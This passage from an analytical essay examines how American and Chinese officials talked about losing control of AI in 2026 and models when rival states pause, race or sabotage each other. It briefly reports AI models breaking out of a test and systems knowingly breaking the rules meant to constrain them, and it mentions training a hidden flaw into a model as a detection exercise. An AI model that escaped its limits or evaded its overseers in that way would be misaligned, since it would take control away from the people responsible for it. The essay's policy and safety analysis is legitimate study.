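
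These remarks are too vague for us to estimate s, the believed chance of control. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax puts s at about 1. One who thinks superintelligence may be too super presumably puts it lower, but he could mean 0.99 or 0.8, which are on opposite sides of the tipping point in the thin-ice example.

His condition that guardrails must not leave America far behind China means that the fear of a rival's lead overrides the fear of losing control whenever the two conflict. Vice-President JD Vance had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Like a cautious player in a trust dilemma, he did not rule out a pause but doubted that the other side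 would join it.

American voters are more worried about AI than their president has been. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said that AI was developing too fast. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That 73 per cent includes people with only mild concerns, and neither poll measured what people would give up for more safety. But public worry could explain Trump's change of tone, regardless of what his intelligence agencies tell him.

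### What American officials have done

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. In July, the administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan was titled *Winning the Race*, but it also called for research into how to control AI systems and understand their inner workings, and for the government to test advanced models for national security risks.

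Some members of Congress have been more direct. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to a Department of Energy programme that tests for risks including loss of control. The bill shows that the fear exists in both parties, though two sponsors are not evidence that most of Congress shares it.

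Chip exports are better evidence than speeches, because they affect how soon China could build a superintelligence. In December 2025 Trump announced he would approve licences for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* defended the decision because AI progress seemed to have levelled off, but advances in 2026 have since refuted that premise.

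A government that feared a Chinese superintelligence would want to keep such chips out of China, whether it expected the superintelligence to obey Beijing or to escape control. The H200 decision therefore suggests that neither fear was strong in the White House that winter, or that officials thought superintelligence was far away. By November 2026 the administration sounded somewhat tougher. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while trying to develop their own chips, and were probably many years behind.

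Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. He was describing a danger from people misusing AI. None of these measures requires an American company to slow down.

### Beijing from July to September

Chinese leaders were talking about human control of AI before the current alarm began. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, said that AI should always remain under human control. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2024 listed the risk that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.

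Xi returned to the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In a *People's Daily* article, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three ways in which China leads global AI governance"), Chen Zhimin (陈志敏, 2026) quotes him calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. In his next sentence, Xi urged countries to oppose stretching "national security" in AI and placing one country's security above another's. Chinese officials commonly use such language about American export controls, so Xi's demand for safety came with a complaint about the measures Washington uses to slow China down.

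A week later, the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published a commentary on the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI models had broken out of a test. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), cited AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control. Zhong Yan also cited the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who expect machines to take over are projecting human behaviour onto them, but concluded that more and more people regarded the risk as real.

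Zhong Yan opposed any refusal to develop AI, and blamed the United States for letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety. Anthropic makes much the same claim about Chinese companies. If each government believes the other side's developers are the careless ones, it has a reason to want its rival to stop developing AI but little reason to do so itself.

The tone hardened in September. On the 10th, the state news site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers feared uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Chinese readers could therefore follow the American debate in their own press, but the Chinese government dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), officials saw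 the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

That suspicion is understandable, because some of the loudest calls came from the heads of companies that were ahead, and Amodei wanted the American lead to set the length of any slowdown. A Chinese official could fear losing control and still think this proposal would leave China permanently second.

### The security minister's essay

On 13 September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine linked to the internet regulator. He heads China's main intelligence agency and would help judge whether an American project was dangerous enough to sabotage, so his view of the danger matters more than most.

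Chen put other dangers first. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that the essay does not mention human extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability. His next concern was cyberthreats, including tools that make it easier to harvest sensitive information. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) describes him as warning of an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, a commentary accompanying a French translation, Puel (2026) likewise finds that the Party worries most about losing command of politics.

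The essay is weak evidence of what Xi or the army thinks about superintelligence, because a minister responsible for internal security can be expected to write about internal security. It does show which AI dangers a senior official considered most urgent in a week when extinction was in the news around the world.

The Party's concern for its own rule could still become a reason for restraint, since an AI that no human could control would end that rule too. But somebody would have to persuade the leadership that such an AI is possible. China can respond to the dangers on Chen's list with censorship, better cyber defences and Chinese models that say what the Party wants, while still developing AI as fast as it can.

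### The *Qiushi* article

Officials read *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, for guidance on doctrine. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met, it published an article by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, the article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI may develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that serious risks to human survival may even arise.

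This is close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control. Unlike Zhong Yan in July, Qing Yuan does not attribute the worry to foreign experts or present it as an American problem. The article adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

Readers disagree about how to translate 智能爆发. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means an intelligence recursion that keeps accelerating. The more literal Chinese equivalent is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb exploding. Qing Yuan's word, 爆发, can also mean an eruption, an outbreak or a surge. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst", in which case the sentence may refer only to the current rapid growth of AI.

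The rest of the article supports the stronger reading. Qing Yuan says earlier that AI can iterate on its own, and that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, which is hard to predict with traditional assessments. The translation of 威胁人类生存 as "threaten human survival" is not in similar doubt.

It is harder to tell how much authority the article carries. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The text gives that reading some support, because Qing Yuan quotes Xi at length but attributes no words about human survival, the article's most striking claim, to him. But *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges face global AI governance?"),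 on Qiushi's website (求是网), reprinted the whole passage on 27 November with that claim unchanged. The editors evidently stood by it, though the reprint is little evidence of what the rest of the Party thinks.

On its own, the sentence would also give the wrong idea of the article. It comes after passages on deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and the danger that a military algorithm's mistake could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan then turns to inequality between rich and poor countries and to differences over ethics. The recommendations include "red lines" that nobody may cross and permanent human control, but they also leave industry room to experiment and do not call for slowing down.

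Qing Yuan suggests starting international cooperation with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust. States that distrust each other often begin this way. But it is a slow way to deal with a threat to human survival, and Qing Yuan complains that global rules take years to negotiate while the technology keeps advancing.

### Chinese rules on runaway systems

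China has more regulation in this area than the United States. Cowhig's *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* gives some details, but they deserve some caution because most come from a summary he had ChatGPT write. According to that summary, a May 2026 government document on AI agents lists 运行失控, "loss of control during operation", as a danger. It calls for access controls, limits on behaviour, security tests and records that let investigators trace what an agent did. A new version of the safety framework, dated 14 September, pays special attention to agents and robots because they can act, whereas earlier systems only produced text or images.

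"Loss of control during operation" covers much more than the escape of a superintelligence. A shopping agent that empties its owner's bank account is out of control in this sense, though its developer can quickly switch it off. Access limits and activity records might help to contain a more capable system, but a superintelligence could get round them. The rules are good evidence that regulators take misbehaving agents seriously, but weaker evidence that anyone in government expects one to threaten the state.

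The ChatGPT summary also says that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, sometimes within one to four hours, and that regulators had registered 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025. Most of this information goes to officials and never reaches the public, so Beijing might learn of a frightening incident in a Chinese laboratory and become much more worried without Washington noticing.

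State media have given some space to people who want to go further. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should be the top priority. The introduction mentioned an open letter calling for a temporary ban on superintelligence. The newspaper added that Zeng's views were not necessarily its own.

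### What Chinese laboratory leaders say

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk openly about AI improving itself, which Qing Yuan presents as dangerous in the *Qiushi* article without telling companies to stop. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Such plans may not amount to a full intelligence recursion, since people may still choose the goals and check the results.

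Western experts used to insist that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories did not really believe in human-level AI. One observer, jacquesthibs, has the impression that this is changing, and that Chinese companies now expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. If this is correct, it would explain why they treat self-improvement as ordinary engineering, because an executive who expects AI to level off at around human ability has little reason to fear that it will overpower everyone.

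Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered another explanation. According to Thorbecke, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". On this view, the absence of frightening incidents is a reason to go faster. If Xu is right about the cause, Chinese fear should grow as Chinese models catch up, but by then the race would be closer and more tense.

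The Chinese press also celebrates the release of powerful models to anyone who wants them. In August, the *Global Times* feature *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) praised Kimi K3, then the world's largest open model by parameter count, as part of the foundation for China's work on AI governance. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Releasing weights may be reasonable for today's models, and it helps poorer countries and Chinese exporters, but it would be a strange policy for a government that thought the next few generations of models might escape human control.

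### What Trump and Xi agreed

Expectations rose before Trump and Xi's planned meeting in September 2026. The Atlantic Council observed in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. The full title adds that they shouldn't be counted out either.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The following day Trump made his remark about "joint guardrails", and Bessent gave CNBC the only specifics. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "SI" should not act autonomously in major military actions. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so its use does not show that the two men discussed superintelligence.

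China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs. Beijing may regard the promise as too modest to publicise, or the Americans may have given the conversation more weight than the Chinese did. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even Bessent's version leaves its scope unclear, because "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing its target, but "major military actions" might not.

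In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding extends that principle to other weapons, which is worthwhile, since a faulty system that started a war would harm both countries. But the understanding deals only with how armed forces use AI. Both countries could comply with it while racing to build a superintelligence, and requiring an officer's approval would not stop an AI that had escaped human control.

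Bessent himself said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

### Which dangers, and what either side has given up

Sorted by danger, the statements of 2026 look like this:

| Danger | American officials | Chinese officials and Party outlets |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Trump called fears of destruction a "hoax", then said superintelligence "may be too super" | Xi wants AI kept under human control; Qing Yuan warns of a threat to human survival; Chen Yixin does not mention extinction |
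| AI acts alone in war | Bessent says both presidents want humans involved | Qing Yuan warns that an algorithm's mistake could escalate a conflict |
| People misuse AI for cyberattacks | Bessent warns of Chinese models | Chen Yixin's second concern |
| AI causes unrest or weakens the government | Not a main theme | Chen Yixin's first concern |
| The rival gets ahead | Trump rejects guardrails that leave America far behind | Officials see calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back |

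Both governments now speak of AI escaping human control, and the clearest official warning comes from China. But officials discuss in more detail the nearer dangers that people can cause with existing AI. The two governments also name different dangers. Bessent worries about Chinese hackers and Chen Yixin about foreign propaganda, so each is partly worried about the other's country.

Neither government has visibly given up anything important because it fears losing control. American export controls cost Nvidia some sales, but they are meant to hold back China. Chinese rules impose tests and paperwork on developers without limiting how capable their models may become. Some American companies have briefly paused training after incidents, but that was their own decision. The Shenzhen promise would be a sacrifice only if one side had wanted to let machines start major attacks by themselves. Either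 government would give up much more by capping the size of training runs, banning AI systems that train their successors, or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

This does not prove that the two governments are unafraid. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, even a frightened government may race if it expects its rival to, so it could behave much as Washington and Beijing do now. A government that thought the danger was a hoax could behave the same way. The two would behave differently if the rival offered a pause that inspectors could check, because only the frightened government would have a reason to accept.

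## When one side fears losing control less than the other

A government that fears losing control of AI might accept a pause that inspectors can check, but its rival may not share that fear. The outcome then depends on which state is ahead. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the same danger, but in their model each state's choice depends only on its own C and on what it expects its rival to do. The same formulas therefore work for states that disagree about the danger, provided each knows what the other thinks.

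In the paper's example, the frontrunner leads by 0.2, the winner takes everything, and a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of losing control. Here, a fearful state has a C of 10 and an unworried one has a C of 1. As before, a state that "pauses" keeps building, but slowly and without risk.

| Who is fearful | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Pauses | Pauses |
| Only the leader | Pauses | Races |
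| Only the laggard | Does what the laggard does | Does what the leader does |
| Neither | Races | Races |

### Both fearful

Both states pause, as they did in the original example once C passed 3.56. They have a second reason to keep to the pause, because each would have a strong reason to sabotage the other's project if it sped up again. Delaney thinks that a state worried enough to attack a rival's project would probably also limit its own, which gives the two a basis for a bargain. The pause is stable as long as both stay afraid and can check on each other. If neither is clearly ahead and both are moderately afraid, they also need some trust, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

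### Only the leader fearful

In the "Subversion" world, the leader's pause lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to 5.7 per cent, but it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent. The leader has given up much of its lead and is still in danger, so it has reason to threaten the laggard's project. The arrangement lasts only as long as the leader tolerates this situation.

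Rendall and colleagues link such cases to the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors can each take a risky step alone, and they disagree about how risky it is, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

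An experiment gives some reason to doubt that greater danger would make the side that is behind more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once, but increased their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. Their choices depended more on the state of the race. Players took more risks after their opponent had taken one, and tended to take more when they were behind. The findings about the state of the race come from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and a setback in a game is far less serious than extinction. Still, many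 players who fell behind chose the unsafe option even though they were risking their own winnings.

A laggard may also be unworried because it does not believe in superintelligence at all. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with these doubts has little reason to race, so the leader could pause fairly safely until that government changed its mind.

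### Only the laggard fearful

Here the laggard can achieve almost nothing by holding back, because if the leader races, the laggard's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 per cent to about 14.6 per cent. The laggard can usefully act on its fear only by threatening the leader's project.

The model allows two stable outcomes. An unworried leader may be willing to go slowly if the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. But if either state expects the other to race, both race. A threat of sabotage might still get them to slow down, if the leader takes it seriously.

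The leader may also need a way to back down without looking weak. Delaney suggests that Washington could say it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. This would be awkward for a president who had called those worries a hoax.

### Neither fearful

Neither state restrains itself, and each threatens the other only because it fears the other's dominance. In the simplest version of Root's model, both countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI reports a similar result from two tabletop exercises, where American and Chinese teams commonly used covert sabotage, which slowed both sides' AI projects but halted neither. This outcome is stable only in the sense that both sides keep racing.

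### Why the fearful side may attack

People usually think of the unworried state as the dangerous one, because it is the one more likely to build something it cannot control. But the fearful state has more reason to attack. The same model gives a rough measure of how much more. Suppose a state could stop its rival's project for good and then finish its own slowly and safely, for a payoff of 1. The table shows how much it would gain, compared with making the best of a race in which its rival does not hold back:

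| | Fearful (C = 10) | Unworried (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Laggard | 2.40 | 1.05 |

If an attack did 2 units of harm to the attacker, mostly through the risk of war, only the fearful laggard would launch one. A fearful leader can partly protect itself by pausing instead.

Some people who fear superintelligence do draw this conclusion. MIRI's essay cites a 2023 TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it broke the rules. Delaney writes that if alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause, forcing a rival to slow down is imperative, even if it means some strikes and a risk of escalation.

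A state that struck a rival's AI project for fear of losing control would see the strike as self-defence on everyone's behalf. But a government that saw no danger in its own project would see the strike as an attempt to cripple it, especially if the attacker kept its own AI programme running. Delaney expects the United States to escalate in that case. A fearful state that wants its motives believed therefore has to stop its own AI work too.

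A state that fears losing control of AI may want to sabotage its rival's projects but lack the means. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. But delay is worth more to a fearful state than to an ambitious one, because the fearful state can use the time for alignment research.

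In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash asked when a state might go to war over AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If that is right, a laggard close to AGI has more reason to fear an attack by the leader than the reverse, whatever the table suggests about motives.

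### The saviour premium

In the cases so far, a state that feared losing control at least slowed down its own project when it could. Tan describes a case in which fear makes a state hurry, because it thinks its rival is even more likely to lose control.

Return to his race, in which one state deploys and the other follows, and suppose the follower gets nothing. Let s be the chance that a state gives itself of keeping control, and let t be the chance it gives its rival. Its payoffs are:

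Leader: sV − (1 − s)C − I

Follower: −(1 − t)C

In Tan's basic model s and t are equal, so the two catastrophe terms cancel. Now they don't. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of leading:

sV − I + C(s − t)

The last term, C(s − t), is what Tan calls the saviour premium. It is the harm that a state believes it prevents by deploying before a more careless rival. Deploying beats following when V is above:

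V = (I − C(s − t)) / s

With I at 5, C at 1,000 and both chances at 0.5, the threshold is 10, as before. If the state believes its rival's chance is 0.495, the premium is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. This equals I, so the threshold falls to zero. A believed edge of half a percentage point is therefore enough to make a state deploy a superintelligence that is worth nothing to it, just to stop the other side from going first. With a believed edge of ten percentage points, it would deploy one that did up to 190 units of harm even when it worked.

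In this case, greater fear speeds up the race. With an edge of a quarter of a point, doubling C from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the threshold from 5 to zero. Warning this government that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as it had thought would therefore make it more willing to deploy.

### When both sides think they are safer

Each government can believe, at the same time, that it is more likely than the other to keep control. Washington may put its own chance of control at 0.5 and Beijing's at 0.495, while Beijing believes the opposite. They can't both be right, but both thresholds still fall to zero. If the two are equally careful, neither prevents any harm by going first, and each has lost a reason to wait.

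Companies already reason like this. Tan points out that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. Anthropic and Zhong Yan each complain about the other country's developers, which could have the same effect. Neither says how large the difference is, but in Tan's example it could be far too small to measure.

A side that believes it is more likely than its rival to keep control of its AI may sometimes be right. Tan suggests that states' chances could differ because they invest different amounts in safety research. If one side's chance of keeping control is 0.5 and the other's is 0.4, and one of them is certain to deploy, everybody is better off if the safer one does. But that is still a poor outcome, because it leaves a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe.

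### If the rival might hold back

The premium depends on an assumption that Tan makes throughout, that the rival will deploy if the state does not. A state can't save the world from a system that nobody was going to build. Let r again be the probability that the rival deploys. The threshold becomes:

V = (I + (1 − s)C − r(1 − t)C) / s

With the half-point edge, the threshold is zero when r is 1, about 10 when r is 0.99 and 101 when r is 0.9. Without the edge, it would be 110 when r is 0.9, so a small edge makes little difference once there is real doubt about the rival.

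When a government thinks it is much more likely than its rival to keep control, more fear can make it hurry. In the formula, a higher C lowers the threshold only if r, the chance that the rival deploys, is greater than (1 − s)/(1 − t), which is the state's own risk divided by its rival's. For the half-point edge, r must be above 99 per cent, and for chances of control of 0.5 and 0.4 it must be above 83 per cent. But if a government puts its own chance at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.5, r only has to be above 20 per cent. This kind of self-confidence is harder to correct with promises from the other side.

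A state's own conduct also affects r. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the belief that there is a race spreads. A state that rushes to get ahead of a rival it thinks is careless, hoping to prevent a disaster, may therefore push that rival into racing carelessly.

The result reverses for a state that thinks it is the less careful one. If it puts its own chance of losing control at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.55, the premium is −50 and the threshold rises to 110. With V at 100, it would rather follow. More fear now makes it less willing to deploy first, and raising C to 10,000 raises the threshold to 1,010. But few governments admit to being the less careful one, and one that also dreaded its rival's dominance might deploy anyway.

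### Two different disagreements

Governments can disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is for anyone who builds it, or about whose laboratories would handle it better. With I at 5 and C at 1,000, the two disagreements do quite different things:

| What a state believes | Threshold if its rival will deploy | Threshold if its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a 50% chance of control | 10 | 1,010 |
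| Both have a 95% chance of control | 5.3 | 58 |
| It has 50%, its rival 49.5% | 0 | 1,010 |
| It has 50%, its rival 55% | 110 | 1,010 |

Disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence is in general mainly makes an agreement harder to reach. If V is 100, a state that expects a 95 per cent chance of keeping control wants to deploy even after its rival has stopped, while a state that expects a 50 per cent chance does not. Disagreement about which state is safer does not change the payoffs in the right-hand column. Two states that each think they are slightly safer than the other could still both prefer a world without superintelligence and sign a treaty, but each would be very quick to break it if it thought the other was about to.

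Evidence about the general danger can come from anywhere, since it concerns the technology. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations by OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute into the 2026 hacking incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Experiments that researchers in both countries could repeat would be better evidence. For example, one team could train a hidden flaw into a model and another could try to find it. As models grew more capable, an optimistic government ought to lower its s if the searchers kept failing, and a pessimistic one ought to raise it if they kept succeeding. Neither result would settle what a superintelligence would do, because none exists to test.

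Comparing the safety of two countries' laboratories requires access to both. The same evaluators would need to run the same tests on each country's strongest models, and compare how often systems had escaped their limits and how the developers responded. Tan recommends independent safety audits, mainly so that each state knows how close its rival is to deploying, but the audits could also be used for this comparison. Counts of published safety reports are a weak substitute, because a laboratory's openness may not reflect how careful it is.

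An accurate comparison could still leave one government in a hurry. Suppose auditors convinced both sides that the safer state's true chance of keeping control was 0.5 and its rival's was 0.4. The rival's threshold would rise to about 263, but the safer state's would fall to −190, because its premium would now be based on fact. The safer state could remove that premium by sharing its methods of control. If this raised its rival's chance to 0.5, both thresholds would return to 10.

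## When one side believes alignment has been solved

Two governments can disagree about the danger of superintelligence for years and still hold back, as long as each knows roughly what the other thinks. A breakthrough in alignment would give them much less time to adjust. Suppose the United States and China have both kept their projects slow because each fears losing control. An American laboratory then reports a method that seems to keep a superintelligence obedient. Whether or not the method works, the American government will change its behaviour as soon as its officials believe it does.

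If Washington believes alignment has been solved, it no longer has a reason of its own to hold back. Only the fear of losing control had kept it from going faster, and it still has its data centres and engineers, so it could speed up within days.

Once Washington believes alignment has been solved, the main danger to Beijing is American dominance, not a loss of control that would harm both countries. Washington wanted to prevent that loss of control as much as Beijing did, but it has no reason to prevent its own dominance.

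Beijing also has little time to respond, because sabotage works only on an unfinished project. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves rivals plenty of time to interfere. David Abecassis, a critic they answer, thinks it could take days to weeks. Some of that time will pass before Chinese spies hear of the breakthrough and their leaders decide whether to believe it. Countries with weak AI programmes are in an even worse position. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state like Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

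### The threshold after a breakthrough

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states can keep a joint pause if C, the cost of loss of control, is above about 1.59. That figure assumes that a racing state has an 85 per cent chance of keeping control. At parity, the threshold is:

C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × 0.5 − 1

With W at 1 and the speed gain B at 1.5, as before, the part of the formula after W/(1 − s) comes to about 0.388 before the final subtraction. Only s changes:

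- With s at 0.85, the threshold is 0.388/0.15 − 1, or about 1.59.
- With s at 0.99, it is 0.388/0.01 − 1, or about 37.8.

At the higher value of s, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of a safe win from 50 to about 81 per cent, but accepts a 0.8 per cent chance of catastrophe. It will choose not to race only if it thinks losing control is almost 38 times as bad as winning is good.

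The original model gives a much smaller rise in the threshold, to about 3.8, because it ties speed to risk through B = (1 − s)/σ. Raising s to 0.99 cuts B from 1.5 to 0.1, and a racing state then beats a pausing one only 52 per cent of the time. That link makes sense for a state that becomes safer by working slowly and testing more. But a breakthrough makes the fast route safer, so the state can still race and B should stay at 1.5. A real method would probably slow developers down somewhat, but even if it halved B, the threshold would be about 25.

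The breakthrough also changes what kind of game the two states are playing. These are one state's expected payoffs with C at 5, before the breakthrough and after both states have the method:

| | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| s = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The top row is a trust dilemma, while the bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma because each state now does better by racing, whatever the other does. Although no outcome has become worse and most have become much better, the two states can no longer maintain the pause by trusting each other.

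A government that put C at 100 would still keep to the pause. But that could change as its engineers grew more confident, because the threshold rises to about 387 at an s of 0.999. Roussel and colleagues expect that if states could choose repeatedly, each would pause until it had more to gain from pre-empting its rival than from further safety work. A breakthrough could bring that point forward by years.

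If only Washington has the method and Beijing keeps pausing, Beijing's outlook also changes, because nearly everything it has to fear is now American dominance. Before the breakthrough, an American sprint meant a 69.5 per cent chance of an obedient American superintelligence and a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. After it, the chances are 80.9 per cent and 0.8 per cent.

### Why a promise would not settle it

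Washington could promise not to use its superintelligence against China, but the promise would face the problem Patell and Guest raise, that a far more powerful future government is hard to bind. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

James Fearon set out the argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it if one side is about to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain once it has. Its rival may then attack even though both know exactly how strong the other is and neither is especially aggressive.

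Suppose everything the United States and China dispute is worth 1 this year and 10 over all later years. China has an even chance of winning a confrontation now, but only a 10 per cent chance once the United States has superintelligence. A confrontation does 2 worth of damage to each side.

If China attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 11 − 2 = 3.5. If it waits, Washington can give it at most 1 this year. Later, China would expect 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 from attacking, so it could no longer threaten to attack, and Washington would not need to give it anything. China therefore attacks now. Both sides would do better under a permanent deal that gave China 4 and the United States 7, since each expects only 3.5 from an attack. China would accept such a deal if it thought Washington would still honour it in year two.

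Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that the outcome depends on how large and how fast the shift in power is. If China's odds were going to fall only from 50 to 46 per cent, waiting would be worth up to 1 + 0.46 × 10 − 2 = 3.6, and Washington could satisfy China with concessions this year. Slightly faster economic growth than a rival's causes small shifts like this, but a breakthrough that lets a stalled superintelligence project resume could cause a very large one.

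States do not always attack when their chance to stop a rival is running out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. But a few Chinese bombs could not disarm the United States, so Washington faced a much smaller loss than Beijing would if superintelligence does what its advocates expect. The case offers some reassurance that leaders are cautious about nuclear powers and major wars, but it is a weaker guide to what they would do if they expected to lose their own deterrent.

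### Real or false, public or secret

If the method works and the laboratory publishes it, Chinese engineers can test and use it. Both states then have an s of 0.99 and, with C at 5, both race. The risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, far below the 15 per cent of a race without the method but above the model's zero risk for a joint pause. The two states also go back to competing for dominance, which gives them reasons for sabotage.

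If the method works but Washington keeps it secret, Beijing will still be pausing while Washington develops AI at full speed. Chinese intelligence might notice the speed but not the reason for it. Beijing would then think that Washington was taking a 15 per cent risk with everyone's lives, and might attack to prevent a catastrophe that was very unlikely to happen. Washington could correct the mistake only by revealing the method. Even when nobody has made a breakthrough, Beijing has to allow for one it has not heard about, which makes it more nervous during any long pause.

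Now suppose the method does not work, so the true s is still 0.85. If the laboratory has published it, Chinese researchers and American sceptics have good reason to look for the flaw, and they may well find it. But Washington might not listen to Chinese criticism, since Beijing would have the same reason to cast doubt on a method that worked. If both governments believe the method works, both race, thinking the risk is 1 per cent when it is 15.

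A false breakthrough is hardest to correct when it is secret, because the only people who can check it work for the government that wants it to be true. In the model, the risk is then 12.3 per cent, slightly lower than when both sides are fooled, because only one of them races. But that is still 15 times what Washington believes the risk to be. A government that prizes its lead will be tempted to keep any breakthrough secret, so a secret mistake is probably more likely than a public one.

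### Sharing the method with a rival

Sharing an alignment method that works would prevent some of these misunderstandings, and Rendall and colleagues have argued that rivals have good reason to share one. The numbers support their argument only in some cases.

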